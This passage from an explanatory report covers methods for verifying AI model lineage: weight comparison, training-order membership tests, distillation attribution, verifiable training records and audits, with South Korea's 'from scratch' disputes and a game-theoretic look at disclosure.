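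*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a third related model to work out which of two models is the parent. The method treats each model as a point whose coordinates are its weights. When two developers fine-tune the same base model for different purposes, the weights usually move in nearly unrelated directions. The directions from the base model to the two derivatives are therefore about 90 degrees apart, a cosine of 0. From either derivative, the directions to the base model and to the other derivative are similar, because both lead back towards the base. If the two derivatives are equally far from the base model, the angle is 45 degrees, a cosine of 0.71. Of the two models being compared, the one with the lower cosine is probably the parent.

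This method gave the right answer for 95.3% of parent-child decisions in a collection of 176 language models from 16 families. It was worse at telling a parent and child from two siblings, with a balanced accuracy of 82.4%. It can fail if one sibling has changed much less than the other and in a similar direction. The correct answers came from what developers had declared on Hugging Face, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well the method works when developers lie. For M, release dates would probably settle the question anyway.

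### South Korea's "from scratch" rule

South Korea's government has made lineage a condition of public support. Its sovereign AI project lends computing power and provides data to companies building national models. The project began with five teams: Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, LG AI Research and NC AI. According to Digital Today, the science ministry's guidance required models to be developed in Korea from design to pretraining and ruled out fine-tuned versions of foreign models. People called this the "from scratch" rule.

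The first accusation concerned Upstage, a startup preparing to go public. Around the start of January 2026, Sionic AI chief executive Ko Suk-hyun published an analysis suggesting that Upstage had fine-tuned its Solar Open 100B model from GLM-4.5-Air, made by the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.AI). The evidence was the cosine similarity of the two models' LayerNorm weights, which KoreaTechDesk gives as 96.8% and Sionic AI as 0.99.

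On 2 January Upstage held a public verification session in Seoul. Its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, showed training logs, saved intermediate versions of the model and a curve of its errors, which started high and gradually fell, as expected when training starts from random weights. Kim compared the accusation to saying that one English dictionary had copied another because both contain the same alphabet. Upstage also presented Pearson correlations, which showed no matching pattern.

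KoreaTechDesk reports that Upstage said only 0.0004% of its model's parameters matched GLM's, but this is probably a misunderstanding. Each model has two sets of LayerNorm weights, and Sionic AI counts about 190,000 weights in one set, so both sets together make up roughly 0.0004% of a model with 100 billion parameters. The figure seems to be the share of the model that the accusation covered, not the share that matched.

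Sionic AI withdrew its conclusion and apologised. In its revised analysis, the average Pearson correlation between Solar and GLM is about 0.01, no higher than for unrelated models. Sionic AI also compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other, in case Upstage had reordered them, and found no match. It correctly adds that LayerNorm weights alone can't establish whether Solar was derived from GLM, but this also applies to the original accusation. A single comparison with an unrelated model would have prevented that accusation.

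### The image encoder that did match

The accusation against Naver Cloud was correct. The image encoder in its HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think model closely matched the one in Alibaba's Qwen, and Naver agreed that the encoder was Alibaba's. This time both the Pearson correlation and the cosine similarity were high, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models*.

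Naver said this didn't matter because the encoder was a standard, replaceable part. It said it had similar technology of its own but had used Alibaba's to make the whole model more stable. It compared the language model to the brain and the encoder to only the optic nerve. Critics replied that an encoder also determines which parts of an image are important, so it performs some of the brain's functions. Industry sources estimated that the encoder made up about 12% of the model's parameters.

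A ministry official told The Asia Business Daily that the ministry had set no specific criteria for the "from scratch" rule and that no global standard existed. Days earlier, however, KoreaTechDesk had reported that the ministry would look for random starting weights and a complete training record, and would disqualify any model that reused trained weights.

On 15 January the ministry eliminated two teams instead of the planned one. NC AI had missed the benchmark threshold, and Naver had passed the benchmarks but failed on independence. Vice minister Ryu Jemyung said that companies could use open-source designs if they cleared the weights and retrained on their own data, but that Naver had used Alibaba's weights unchanged (*Fate Determined by Originality Criteria*, The Asia Business Daily, 2026). Jie reports in The Investor that officials also objected to Naver's use of the encoder in a closed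 form that didn't allow its weights to be updated. Naver sent a written explanation after the controversy began, but the ministry did not consider it because the evaluation was already under way. Upstage advanced to the next round with SK Telecom and LG AI Research.

The decision follows from the rule as the ministry's guidance described it, but the process was harsh. Ryu said the ministry would write more detailed guidelines for the next round, possibly with graded scores. Those guidelines would have been more useful before the first round. Kyung-jeon Lee, a professor at Kyung Hee University, gave Digital Today a reasonable argument against the rule, saying that what matters is whether a country has the right and ability to modify and run the model independently. Naver's encoder arguably met that standard, since Naver could keep using the weights it had or replace them.

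Naver had also disclosed the encoder. Ryu said that Naver's technical report mentioned the parts in question. A statistical match drew attention to the encoder, but the disclosure was enough to disqualify the company. If future applicants conclude that it is safer not to disclose, the ministry will have to rely more on tests. Model M would have failed the rule on both its base model and its image encoder.

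### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

In a similar dispute in China, an anonymous group called HonestAGI alleged on GitHub in July 2025 that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group measured the spread of the weights in each layer's attention mechanism and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models across layers. Huawei's research lab denied training its model on top of another company's but acknowledged using some open-source code. Somebody who claimed to work on Pangu then supported the accusation in an anonymous letter. No independent investigation has publicly settled the dispute.

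The statistic is weaker than it looks, because it reduces each layer to a handful of numbers. Subtracting the average exposed the error in the Upstage case but doesn't help here, because if the spread of the weights tends to rise with depth in most models, two unrelated profiles will still correlate strongly. The figure of 0.927 means little without the same calculation for many unrelated pairs. Since Huawei released the model's weights, anyone can run a better test, although it would have to be like Zhu and colleagues' second test because the two models have different designs.

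### Testing against the order of the training data

If M's developer sells access to M without releasing its weights, the base model's owner can still test M using its own training records. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that relies on language models retaining text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. Developers normally shuffle their data, so the order is random, and a model from a separate training run has no way of reflecting it.

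The null hypothesis, the assumption that the test tries to disprove, is that M is independent of the base model's randomly ordered training run. The tester takes a sample of passages from the base model's training data, notes each one's position in the run and asks M how likely it finds the text. Some passages are easier to predict than others, so the tester subtracts the score that an unrelated reference model gives. The test statistic is

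ρ = rank correlation between [log P_M(passage) − log P_ref(passage)] and the passage's position

If M is independent of the run, ρ should be close to 0 and has a known distribution, so the tester can calculate an exact p-value. Because the data's content makes no difference, two developers who trained on identical web pages in different orders would appear independent.

The correlation ρ is tiny even for a true derivative, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. Reaching a p-value of 0.001 takes roughly (3.1/ρ)² passages, which is about 96,000 for a correlation of 0.01 and 9.6 million for 0.001.

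Kuditipudi and colleagues tried the method on Pythia and OLMo, two model families with public training data. The results depend heavily on what information the tester can get from the suspect model.

| What the tester can get | Amount needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for chosen passages | 100,000 passages of 64 tokens for Pythia; 1 to 5 million for OLMo | p of 10⁻⁸ or less for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models |
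| Only text replies to chosen prompts | 3 million prompts with one reply each | p = 0.00016 for OLMo-7B |
| Only text that the suspect has already written, checked for phrases from the training data | 1.28 million tokens | Median p = 0.025 for an unmodified Pythia model |
| The same kind of text, compared with retrained copies of the original model | 640 tokens | Median p = 0.0014 for OLMo 2 7B |

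The method is affordable if the tester can query the suspect model. The researchers estimated that covering 64 million tokens through OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini would have cost $179.20 in May 2025. Further training also does little to hide the link. They still got a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁶ for a Pythia model whose training had doubled in length after the part they tested, so M's extra 40% should not hide its origin. Three of the fine-tuned models that came closest to escaping detection had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, which few commercial developers would accept.

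Testing is much harder with only the suspect model's published text. Counting shared phrases requires far too much text to identify the model behind a social media account. Retraining copies on reshuffled data requires much less text, but it is expensive, and in small-scale trials it stopped working once the developer had fine-tuned the suspect model on as much as 1% of the original data.

The test also revealed an unexpected error. According to its documentation, one Pythia model was trained on a version of the dataset without duplicates. The model showed no correlation with the order of that version but a very strong one (p ≈ 10⁻⁶⁰) with the order of the version that included duplicates. Somebody had probably mislabelled the file. Pythia's makers are a non-profit and had nothing to gain from the error, so lineage statements are worth testing even when they are made honestly.

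The test may work better on Pythia than on most commercial models, though, because a nearly identical model, trained on almost the same data in a different order, was available as the reference. With that reference and 20 million tokens, the p-value for one model was about 10⁻¹⁹. It was 0.008 with Meta's Llama 3 as the reference and 0.21 with no reference. Few commercial base models have such a close match, so their owners might need many more queries.

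Only someone with the base model's training order can run the test, and many developers won't share it because of copyright claims and competition. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only part of the order, such as that of the Wikipedia articles. An outsider would still have to trust that the order is genuine. A dishonest accuser could score the passages with M, sort them by score, and present the result as the base model's training order. Publishing a hash of the order before M's release would rule this out.

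### Why similar answers produce false matches

If the base model's training order is unavailable, a tester can instead ask two models the same questions and count how often they agree. This works well if unrelated models answer differently. Li and colleagues tried an output test of this kind on 160 real parent-child pairs and 2,400 unrelated pairs. The rates they report imply that it found 146 of the real pairs and wrongly matched one unrelated pair.

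This kind of test works much less well if two developers have used the same data. Kuditipudi and colleagues compared two Pythia models from separate training runs, one on the full dataset and the other on the version without duplicates. Their similarity was 0.80, higher than the 0.77 between one of the models and its own fine-tuned derivative. Taken at face value, the result put the chance that the two separately trained models were independent at about one in 100,000.

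Most large developers train on many of the same web pages, including chatbot-written ones, so some agreement is normal even without distillation.

### Tracing a teacher

*Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, December 2025) describes a more specific test for distillation than general resemblance, which traces individual sentences in a reasoning model's answers. The method takes an answer from the distilled model and measures how likely each sentence is under the teacher, the student before distillation and the student afterwards. A sentence's probability is the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities, so long sentences don't automatically score lower.

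If the teacher gives a sentence a probability of 0.6 and the original student gives it 0.1, the sentence probably came from the teacher. If the original student gives it a much higher probability than the teacher does, it came from the student. If both give it 0.3 but the distilled student gives it 0.7, distillation strengthened something the student could already do. The remaining sentences are about equally likely under all three models.

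In tests on maths and science questions with models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and others, teacher sentences and strengthened sentences made up more than 70% of the output on average. Teacher sentences were most common near the beginning, where the model analyses the question and plans its answer. In the models distilled from R1, they were also more common in correct answers than in wrong ones. This is good evidence that students reproduce a teacher's patterns on new problems. But the method works only if the tester knows the teacher and has the original student, so it can explain a known distillation but can't test an accusation of one.

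Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, start with a list of suspected teachers instead. One of them works for OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in such a test. For each candidate teacher, they collect answers to public questions and calculate

score = (older version's prediction error) − (current version's prediction error)

The errors measure how badly each version of the suspect model predicts a candidate's answers. Suppose the older version's errors are 0.6 on candidate A's answers and 1.1 on candidate B's, and the current version's are 0.6 and 0.8. The error on B's answers fell by 0.3 and the error on A's did not change, so training between the two versions moved the model towards B. The current errors alone would favour A, but only because A's answers were easier to predict.

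The researchers distilled 19 small models and tested each against four possible teachers. Their method found the right teacher every time. Using only the current version's error did worse than guessing for two of the three actual teachers. When they applied the method to Alibaba's QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 was the best match. That result is more suggestive than conclusive, because they could compare only the candidates they had chosen, and real candidates may have learned from one another. If M's closed rival had learned from another company's model, a test that included that model but not the rival could wrongly identify that model as the teacher.

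### Does the trace survive further training?

Rawat and colleagues' method needs a version of the model from before the distillation, which outsiders often can't get. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested the method with and without such a version on 12 public models that various groups had built by further training two of DeepSeek's distilled models. On maths questions, the method identified R1 as the teacher of all 12 when it had the pre-distillation version, but of only three when the older version it used was already distilled. On everyday conversation, it identified R1 for at most four, even with the pre-distillation version.

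The SCOUT method uses only the models' current answers. It replaces each word with its part of speech and counts short sequences, such as adjective, noun, verb. This removes most of the subject matter and keeps the sentence structure. SCOUT then checks whether the suspect model is closer to one candidate than expected, given how similar the candidates are to each other. It identified R1 as the source for all 12 models on both maths and conversation, and correctly ruled R1 out for the two base models from before the distillation.

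This is impressive, but all 12 models descend from two small ones with the same teacher. DeepSeek had trained those two on about 800,000 examples, four times as many as M's developer took from the closed rival. Perfect scores are also common in small trials. *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) reports 100% accuracy in a test that also used R1 as the teacher. In *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026), a different method attributed two students of GPT, one built on Qwen and the other on Llama, to the GPT family. That at least suggests the trace comes from the teacher, not the base model.

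Jang and colleagues warn that a model may have been distilled even if SCOUT finds no clear match. The real teacher may not be on the list, or later training may have removed the trace. A developer can also disguise the teacher's style by paraphrasing its answers. M's developer, for example, could have a cheap model reword all 200,000. In *Poster* (2026), students trained on paraphrased answers fell between the distilled and the independent models. The test worked again once the researchers trained their comparison models on paraphrased text too, but an auditor would have to guess that the developer had paraphrased the answers.

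The rival's owner could get firmer evidence by watermarking its answers in advance. *Watermark Basins* (2026) describes earlier research showing that a student trained on watermarked text keeps a trace that the owner can check with a secret key. An independent developer's model is very unlikely to match the key by accident, though it might if the developer collected the owner's text from the web. Watermarks don't help with answers collected before the owner added them, and Rawat and colleagues note that later training can often weaken or remove them.

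Even an accurate test produces many false accusations if most of the developers being checked are innocent. Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 models, 20 of which were secretly distilled from a particular rival. A test that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others would produce 19 correct accusations and about 10 false ones. A match is a good reason to ask the developer for its records, such as the training logs that Upstage had kept and used to answer its accuser, but it is not enough to justify a fine or a sanction.

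### What the tests could find in Model M

The table assumes that each tester has the access described. If M is closed, only its developer, or a regulator or auditor with access to the model, could compare its weights.

| Link in M's lineage | Comparing weights | Testing against training order | Tracing a teacher from answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight base model | Yes, very reliably, even after 40% more pretraining | Yes, if the base model's owner has kept the order of its data | No; similar answers may only reflect shared data |
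| Developer's own text | No | Probably, if the developer provides the order it used | No |
| Closed rival's 200,000 answers | No | No | Possibly, if the rival is among the candidates and nobody reworded the answers |
| Third model, which graded M's answers | No | No | Unlikely, since M trained on its scores and not on its text |
| Fourth model's image encoder | Yes, by testing that component separately | No; researchers have tried this only on language models | No |

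## Checking a lineage claim against training records

Tests on the finished Model M reveal little about the text its developer collected or the model that graded M's answers. The developer's own records would reveal both, but the developer won't want to publish its data or weights, and outsiders can't tell whether it wrote the records during training or made them up afterward. The easiest first step is to make the records hard to alter later.

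### Hashes, signatures and dates

During training, M's developer can compute a hash, or digital fingerprint, of every dataset and every checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved partway through). An employee signs the list of hashes with a digital key, and an outside service records the date. This takes little effort. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) reports that hashing a model with 8 billion parameters, along with the extra numbers its training program keeps, took around 15 seconds on an Apple M3 chip.

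The signed record can cover more than data. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists training scripts, software versions, settings, the type of chip, and start and end times. The signature also covers the hash of the finished model, so nobody can attach the record to a different model. *Atlas* (2025) describes how to chain such records. Each step's record includes the hash of the previous one, and all of them go into a public log that people can add to but not edit. For M, the chain would run from the downloaded base model through continued pretraining and fine-tuning to the last stage. If the weights at the end of one stage have a different hash from the weights at the start of the next, the developer has left something out.

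A developer can also combine the hashes of a million documents into one by building a Merkle tree, which means hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, and so on. If the developer publishes only the top hash, it can later prove that a particular document was in the dataset by showing that document and 20 hashes from the tree. A basic Merkle tree can't be used to prove that a document was absent.

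If a dispute arises in 2028, an auditor can hash the stored files and confirm that they are the ones the developer signed for in 2026. Matching hashes don't show that the list was complete, because the listed files would still match if the developer had left off the closed rival's 200,000 answers. They also don't show that M learned from those files, since the developer could have signed for a clean dataset and trained on another. Dated records still make lying harder, because the developer has to commit to an account before it knows what it will be accused of.

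### Re-running parts of the training

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a way to tie the records to the model. The developer saves a checkpoint every so many steps and records its settings and the order in which it used the data. An auditor loads one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next one and compares the result with the developer's. The two never match exactly, because of small differences in how computers do arithmetic, so the auditor accepts the stretch if

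distance between the re-run checkpoint and the recorded one < δ

where δ is a tolerance that the auditor sets. To save money, the auditor repeats only the stretches where the weights changed most, on the theory that a forger has to make big jumps.

A record must begin either with random weights or with a model that has a valid record of its own. M's developer would therefore need the base model's record. If the company that trained the base model never kept one, or won't share it, M's developer can show only that M started from the public file.

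Jia and colleagues argued that forging a record would take at least as much computation as honest training, but other researchers soon found a shortcut. A forger who has the final weights can save evenly spaced points on a straight line from some starting point to those weights, present them as checkpoints, and alter the data so that training on it barely moves the weights. If the verifier's tolerance is wide enough, every step between checkpoints passes. All seven inventors of the method later contributed to *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), which presented forgeries that needed even less computation and concluded that nobody could make the method provably secure without a better theory of how training works.

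### Checking which data went in

Proof-of-Learning was meant to show that a developer had done the work of training a model. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) set out to show which data the developer had used, and to catch a forger willing to spend a lot on computing.

Their first defence concerns the random numbers that set a model's starting weights and shuffle its data. The developer has to derive them from a seed that depends on the data itself:

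seed = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₙ) ∘ r)

H is a hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the pieces of training data, ∘ means joining end to end, and r is a small number the developer picks so that it can run more than one experiment. Changing a single character of the data produces an unrelated shuffle. A developer can't invent a clean dataset afterwards, because the new dataset's shuffle wouldn't fit the saved checkpoints. M's starting weights come from its base model, so for M the seed could fix only the order of the data.

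The second defence relies on the fact that a model is briefly better at predicting text it has just seen:

memorisation of a passage = average loss on unseen text − loss on the passage

Loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. If loss averages 3.0 on unseen text and is 2.8 on a training passage, the passage's memorisation score is 0.2. The score should jump at the first checkpoint after the passage appears in the training order. An auditor needs to test only about 1% of the passages, which adds about 1.3% to the computation used for training. The auditor then re-runs any training segment that looks suspicious.

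Choi and colleagues tried this on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model, trained in 18 segments, and on published checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters. The memorisation test exposed straight-line forgeries and records stitched together from two training runs. It missed extra data the researchers secretly added to one segment, because an auditor can't test for text they don't know about. But the weights changed unusually fast in that segment, even when the added computer code made up only 5% of the data, and re-running the segment confirmed the problem.

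These are demonstrations against particular attacks, and they don't give a general detection rate. Choi and colleagues say that a modest amount of data added to a few segments would escape, so the method can't yet find a copyrighted book or a planted backdoor. For random re-runs, at least, the odds are easy to work out. If undeclared data affects a share f of the segments and the auditor re-runs n of them, then

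chance of re-running an affected segment ≈ 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose M's continued pretraining had 1,000 segments and the auditor repeats 20 of them, at 2% of the original cost. If the developer scattered the rival's answers over 100 segments, the auditor has an 88% chance of repeating at least one of those segments. If the answers were all in one segment, the chance is 2%.

The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own training data as it trains, so it can't be used to check the stage in which another model graded M's answers. And the auditor needs access to the developer's data, weights and code.

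### Getting identical results on different chips

A forged record can pass if its errors stay within the tolerance, so it would help to do without one. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and different chips add numbers in different orders. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) have the developer calculate with more digits than the model needs and round the results. Occasionally two chips' results still fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, so the developer logs which way it rounded in close cases and the auditor rounds the same way.

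Training with a rounding log gave exactly the same weights on three types of Nvidia chip, for an image model with 23 million parameters and a GPT-2 model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the developer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The log for GPT-2 took up about 20 megabytes per step, less than a hundredth of the space needed to save the weights each time.

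The auditor repeats the training, and the developer and auditor each put the hashes of their checkpoints in a Merkle tree. If the top hashes match, the developer trained the model as it said. If they don't, the two sides work down the tree to find the first checkpoint that differs, which takes ten comparisons for 1,024 checkpoints. A judge can then repeat only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it to see who is right, which protects the developer from false accusations by a careless or corrupt auditor.

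An exact match rules out an incomplete list, because a full re-run without the rival's answers would produce different weights. But the auditor has to repeat all of the training, which takes at least another 4 × 10²³ operations for M's continued pretraining alone. The developer also has to trust the auditor with its weights.

Arun and colleagues, most of whom work for the computing company Gensyn, get identical results by making every chip add numbers in the same order. This slowed the training of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters by about 60%. Their system is for customers who pay two or more companies to do the same training job. If the results differ, a referee finds the first operation on which the companies disagree and repeats only that. The customer gets the right answer as long as one company is honest. The system is less useful for checking M, since somebody would still have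 to pay for a second training run.

### Proofs that keep the data and weights private

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the numbers. The developer first publishes commitments to its data and weights. Like hashes, these keep the data and weights secret but prevent the developer from changing them later without detection. The developer then proves that training on the committed data turns one set of weights into the next. Checking the proof is quick, but Arun and colleagues estimate that producing it takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the calculation itself.

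That is too much for pretraining, but proving small fine-tuning jobs is becoming feasible. A 2024 system called Kaizen took about 15 minutes to prove one training step for a network with 10 million parameters. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved LoRA fine-tuning steps for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. For a single training example, the proof took 122 to 249 seconds on one GPU, and the commitments took another 156 to 554. Anyone could then check the result in under four seconds. At that rate, proving fine-tuning on 200,000 answers would take 21 months for the smallest model and five years for the slowest. A hundred GPUs would reduce that to between six and 19 days if the work divided evenly. A large company could afford this if a regulator insisted.

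*ZKPROV* (2025) ties the finished model to datasets with signed descriptions, without proving every training step. This takes less computation but presumably leaves more room for undeclared data.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a "proof of training", but the proof shows only how well a committed model predicts text that the auditor has chosen. Liang and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee of provenance. It could still help indirectly, because the test that compares a model with the order of another model's training data uses such scores, and the proof would let an auditor run that test without seeing the weights. Each proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion. These figures are totals of separately timed components. For the smaller models, scoring 100,000 passages would take seven to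 ten weeks on one GPU.

The developer has to commit to its model before it sees the auditor's text. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) found that six of nine published schemes for certifying models were at least partly vulnerable because a developer could learn the test data first and train a model to pass.

| Method | Size of language model | Cost | What a pass shows |
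|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Up to 1 billion | 1.3% of training computation, plus re-runs | The declared data probably accounts for most of the training |
| Srivastava and colleagues | 117 million | Training 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, plus a full re-run | The declared data and settings produce exactly these weights |
| Arun and colleagues | 1 billion | About 60% more time, and at least two runs | The same, if one company is honest |
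| Liao and colleagues | 3 to 13 billion | 278 to 803 seconds per example on one GPU | Each LoRA update follows from the committed data |
| Liang and colleagues | Up to 13 billion | 131 seconds per 512 tokens at the largest size | The model's score on a text, and nothing about its training |

### Secure hardware

Some chips can run a program in a sealed area that even the computer's owner can't read or alter. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that an outsider can rely on this because the hardware signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch, and the signature can be traced to the chip's manufacturer. Nvidia has extended the protection from ordinary processors to its GPUs and the links between them. If the loaded program hashes its data before training on it, the signed statement can connect M to that data while keeping both private.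 *Laminator* (2024) demonstrated such statements on Intel processors, including one that binds a model to its training data and settings.

Older GPUs have no sealed area, and training a large model on a protected processor alone is usually impractical. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes keeping the model on the protected processor, sending the heavy calculations to an unprotected GPU, and having the protected processor repeat a random sample of them.

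Secure hardware is probably the most practical way to check a full-sized training run, because it doesn't require anyone to repeat the run or spend months on a proof. But it requires trust in the manufacturer, and Srivastava and colleagues point out that its guarantees fail if an attacker extracts the signing key from a single GPU. The hardware also can't verify where a file came from. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* that secure hardware can't settle disputes about data by itself, and would combine it with zero-knowledge proofs tied to a list of sources and licences. So far, people have used secure hardware more for testing models than for tracing them. *Attestable Audits* (2025), for example, describes a prototype that uses it to run standard benchmarks on Llama 3.1.

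Other proposals would help find training that a developer hasn't declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sketches a device that hashes and timestamps everything entering or leaving a data centre. The developer would later have to show that its declared work accounts for all that traffic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that individual chips could save occasional snapshots of the weights they hold, and estimates that this is one to five years away. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes requiring any re-run to reproduce the values that the chips or network devices logged, so that a forged record would have to match evidence outside the developer's control.

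### Auditors, regulators and whistleblowers

People can check things that can't be verified with a hash, such as whether a contractor exists. An auditor on site can pick training examples at random and ask for the contract, web address or collection log behind each one. China's standard for generative AI already includes a similar check for assessors to carry out.

The result of an audit depends heavily on where the sample comes from. Suppose M's developer has a billion documents for continued pretraining and keeps the rival's 200,000 answers in the same collection. A random sample of 1,000 would have only an 18% chance of including any of the answers. If the auditor instead sampled each training stage separately, all 1,000 examples from the fine-tuning stage would be the rival's answers.

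The EU's AI Office can demand documents from a company and fine it for giving misleading answers or failing to answer. But the office relies on what the company sends, and may not notice if something is missing.

Some of the deepest inspections so far have come from authors' lawsuits against OpenAI and Anthropic. But the authors' lawyers were looking for copyrighted books and had no particular reason to ask about teacher models or graders.

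Whistleblowers can report facts that aren't in any file. Since August 2026, EU law has protected people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act, but this may be of little benefit to an engineer in San Francisco or Beijing. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who warn of catastrophic risks, but a hidden teacher model seldom poses such a risk. The state's general whistleblower law is more useful here because it covers employees who report a suspected breach of the law, such as a false AB 2013 summary, to a government agency.

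No published audit seems to have checked a commercial model's whole lineage against its training records. South Korea's contest for national models came closest, because the government ruled on where the weights came from and Upstage showed its training logs in public. But the contest was about foreign weights rather than whole lineages, and Upstage chose what to show. Bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute mostly test what a model can do.

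### A rival's answers labelled as human writing

Suppose M's developer deletes every mention of the rival from the 200,000 answers and labels them "written by contractors". It hashes the file, signs the record and trains exactly as recorded. The hashes match, a full re-run gives the same weights, a zero-knowledge proof would be valid, and secure hardware would confirm that the right program used the right file. All of these checks pass because the developer did train on that file and lied only about where the answers came from.

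A device that logs a data centre's traffic would help only if the developer had queried the rival's model from inside that data centre. An employee could just as easily collect the model's answers on a laptop elsewhere and upload them as a single file.

The developer's financial accounts are a better place to look. Each answer is about 375 words long. If a person needs 20 minutes to write one, the whole set takes about 67,000 hours, or $1.7 million at $25 an hour. If people wrote the answers, an auditor would expect to find contracts, payments and the names of hundreds of writers. Buying the same text from a chatbot would cost $1,500 if it charges $15 per million tokens. A developer could fake the paperwork, but it would need other people's help, and any of them might reveal it.

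The developer may also have been deceived. Contractors paid to write answers can paste them from a chatbot, and the answers are then wrongly labeled as human-written even though the invoices are real. Records of how long each answer took would reveal the most obvious cases, such as a 375-word answer finished in 40 seconds.

The rival's owner could provide firmer evidence if it keeps logs of its model's answers. A regulator could ask M's developer for a hash of each training example and the owner for a hash of each logged answer, then look for matches without showing either company the other's text. Both companies would first have to strip out formatting in the same way, because one extra space changes a hash. The method would not detect reworded answers.

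A regulator would probably do best to start with a test that traces a teacher model from the finished model's answers. From a match, an auditor would know which of M's many datasets to sample and whose invoices to request. If the truth comes out without such a lead, it will most likely be because the engineer who collected the answers reported it.

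## Making disclosure hold across countries

A reliable check on lineage changes little if nobody can penalise a developer who fails it. Developers in different countries compete for the same customers, so each has to consider what its foreign rivals will do as well as how its own government might act. A simple game shows how large a penalty would have to be and why it matters which other developers face it.

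### Two developers in two countries

Suppose developers A and B work in different countries, and each decides whether to publish a full lineage statement. The table gives their payoffs, with A's first. The numbers are invented.

| | B discloses | B hides |
|---|---|---|
| **A discloses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A hides** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If two rival developers both disclose, customers trust both products more, and each developer learns about as much as it reveals. A developer that discloses alone helps its rival and claimants' lawyers and gets nothing in return.

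If B discloses, A gets 4 by hiding and 3 by disclosing. If B hides, A gets 2 by hiding and 0 by disclosing. Whatever B does, A does better by hiding, and the same is true for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both hide and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both disclosed.

Now suppose both countries penalise hiding. The expected penalty is

e = p × S

where p is the chance of detection and S is the sanction. A developer that hides now gets 4 − e if the other discloses and 2 − e if the other hides.

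- If e is below 1, both developers still hide.
- If e is between 1 and 2, each does best to copy the other, so mutual disclosure and mutual hiding are both stable.
- If e is above 2, each does better to disclose whatever the other does.

In the middle range, developers can get stuck hiding. When e is 1.5, each gets only 0.5 if both hide, but neither gains by disclosing alone, because a lone discloser gets 0. This fits the large developers who hadn't published the EU's training summary better than a "game of chicken", which is what Open Future suggested they were playing as they waited for somebody else to go first. In chicken, a player gives way if the other clearly won't, but in the middle range a developer that expects its rivals to stay silent stays silent too. A regulator might break that deadlock with little effort by getting several developers to publish on the same day.

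Pushing e above 2 requires a large sanction if detection is poor. With a 90% chance of detection, a sanction of 2.3 is enough. With a 10% chance, the sanction has to exceed 20, which is five times the most a developer can earn in this game.

If only A's country imposes a penalty, B always hides. If A's expected penalty is 2.5, A discloses and gets 0, because hiding would leave it with −0.5, and B gets 4. If A's expected penalty is only 1.5, A hides and gets 0.5. So a country that acts alone either puts its own developer at a disadvantage or fines it now and then without getting a disclosure. That gives the country good reason to apply its rules to every developer that sells there.

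The game covers only one release, but developers release new models often, so A could respond to B's silence by withholding its own next statement. Suppose each release matters d times as much as the one before, and a single lapse ends disclosure for good. Steady disclosure is then worth 3/(1 − d), and hiding is worth 4 + 2d/(1 − d). Disclosure is at least as good if d is ½ or more, even without a penalty. Most companies probably care that much about their next release, but the arrangement works only if each can tell when the other has lapsed, which is easy when a statement is missing. False statements are hard to detect, and the game doesn't include them, although a developer with something to hide might well make one. The game also leaves out governments' own interests, which may include protecting a national champion.

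The payoffs also depend on what the developer has to disclose. Competitors learn little from a base model's name, so a developer that discloses alone might get 1.8 instead of 0, and one that hides alone might get 3.1 instead of 4. Any expected penalty above 0.2 would then make disclosure the better choice in every case. Getting a developer to name a teacher model it used in breach of that model's terms would require a far larger penalty.

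Several existing arrangements could supply one:

| Arrangement | Whom it reaches | How anyone would notice an omission | What it can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU market rules | Every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market | Document requests, tips, tests on the model | Money and market access |
| Government purchasing | Bidders for public contracts | Blank fields in a bid, reports from insiders | Contracts |
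| Model hubs | Anyone who uploads weights | Comparing weights | Listing and visibility |
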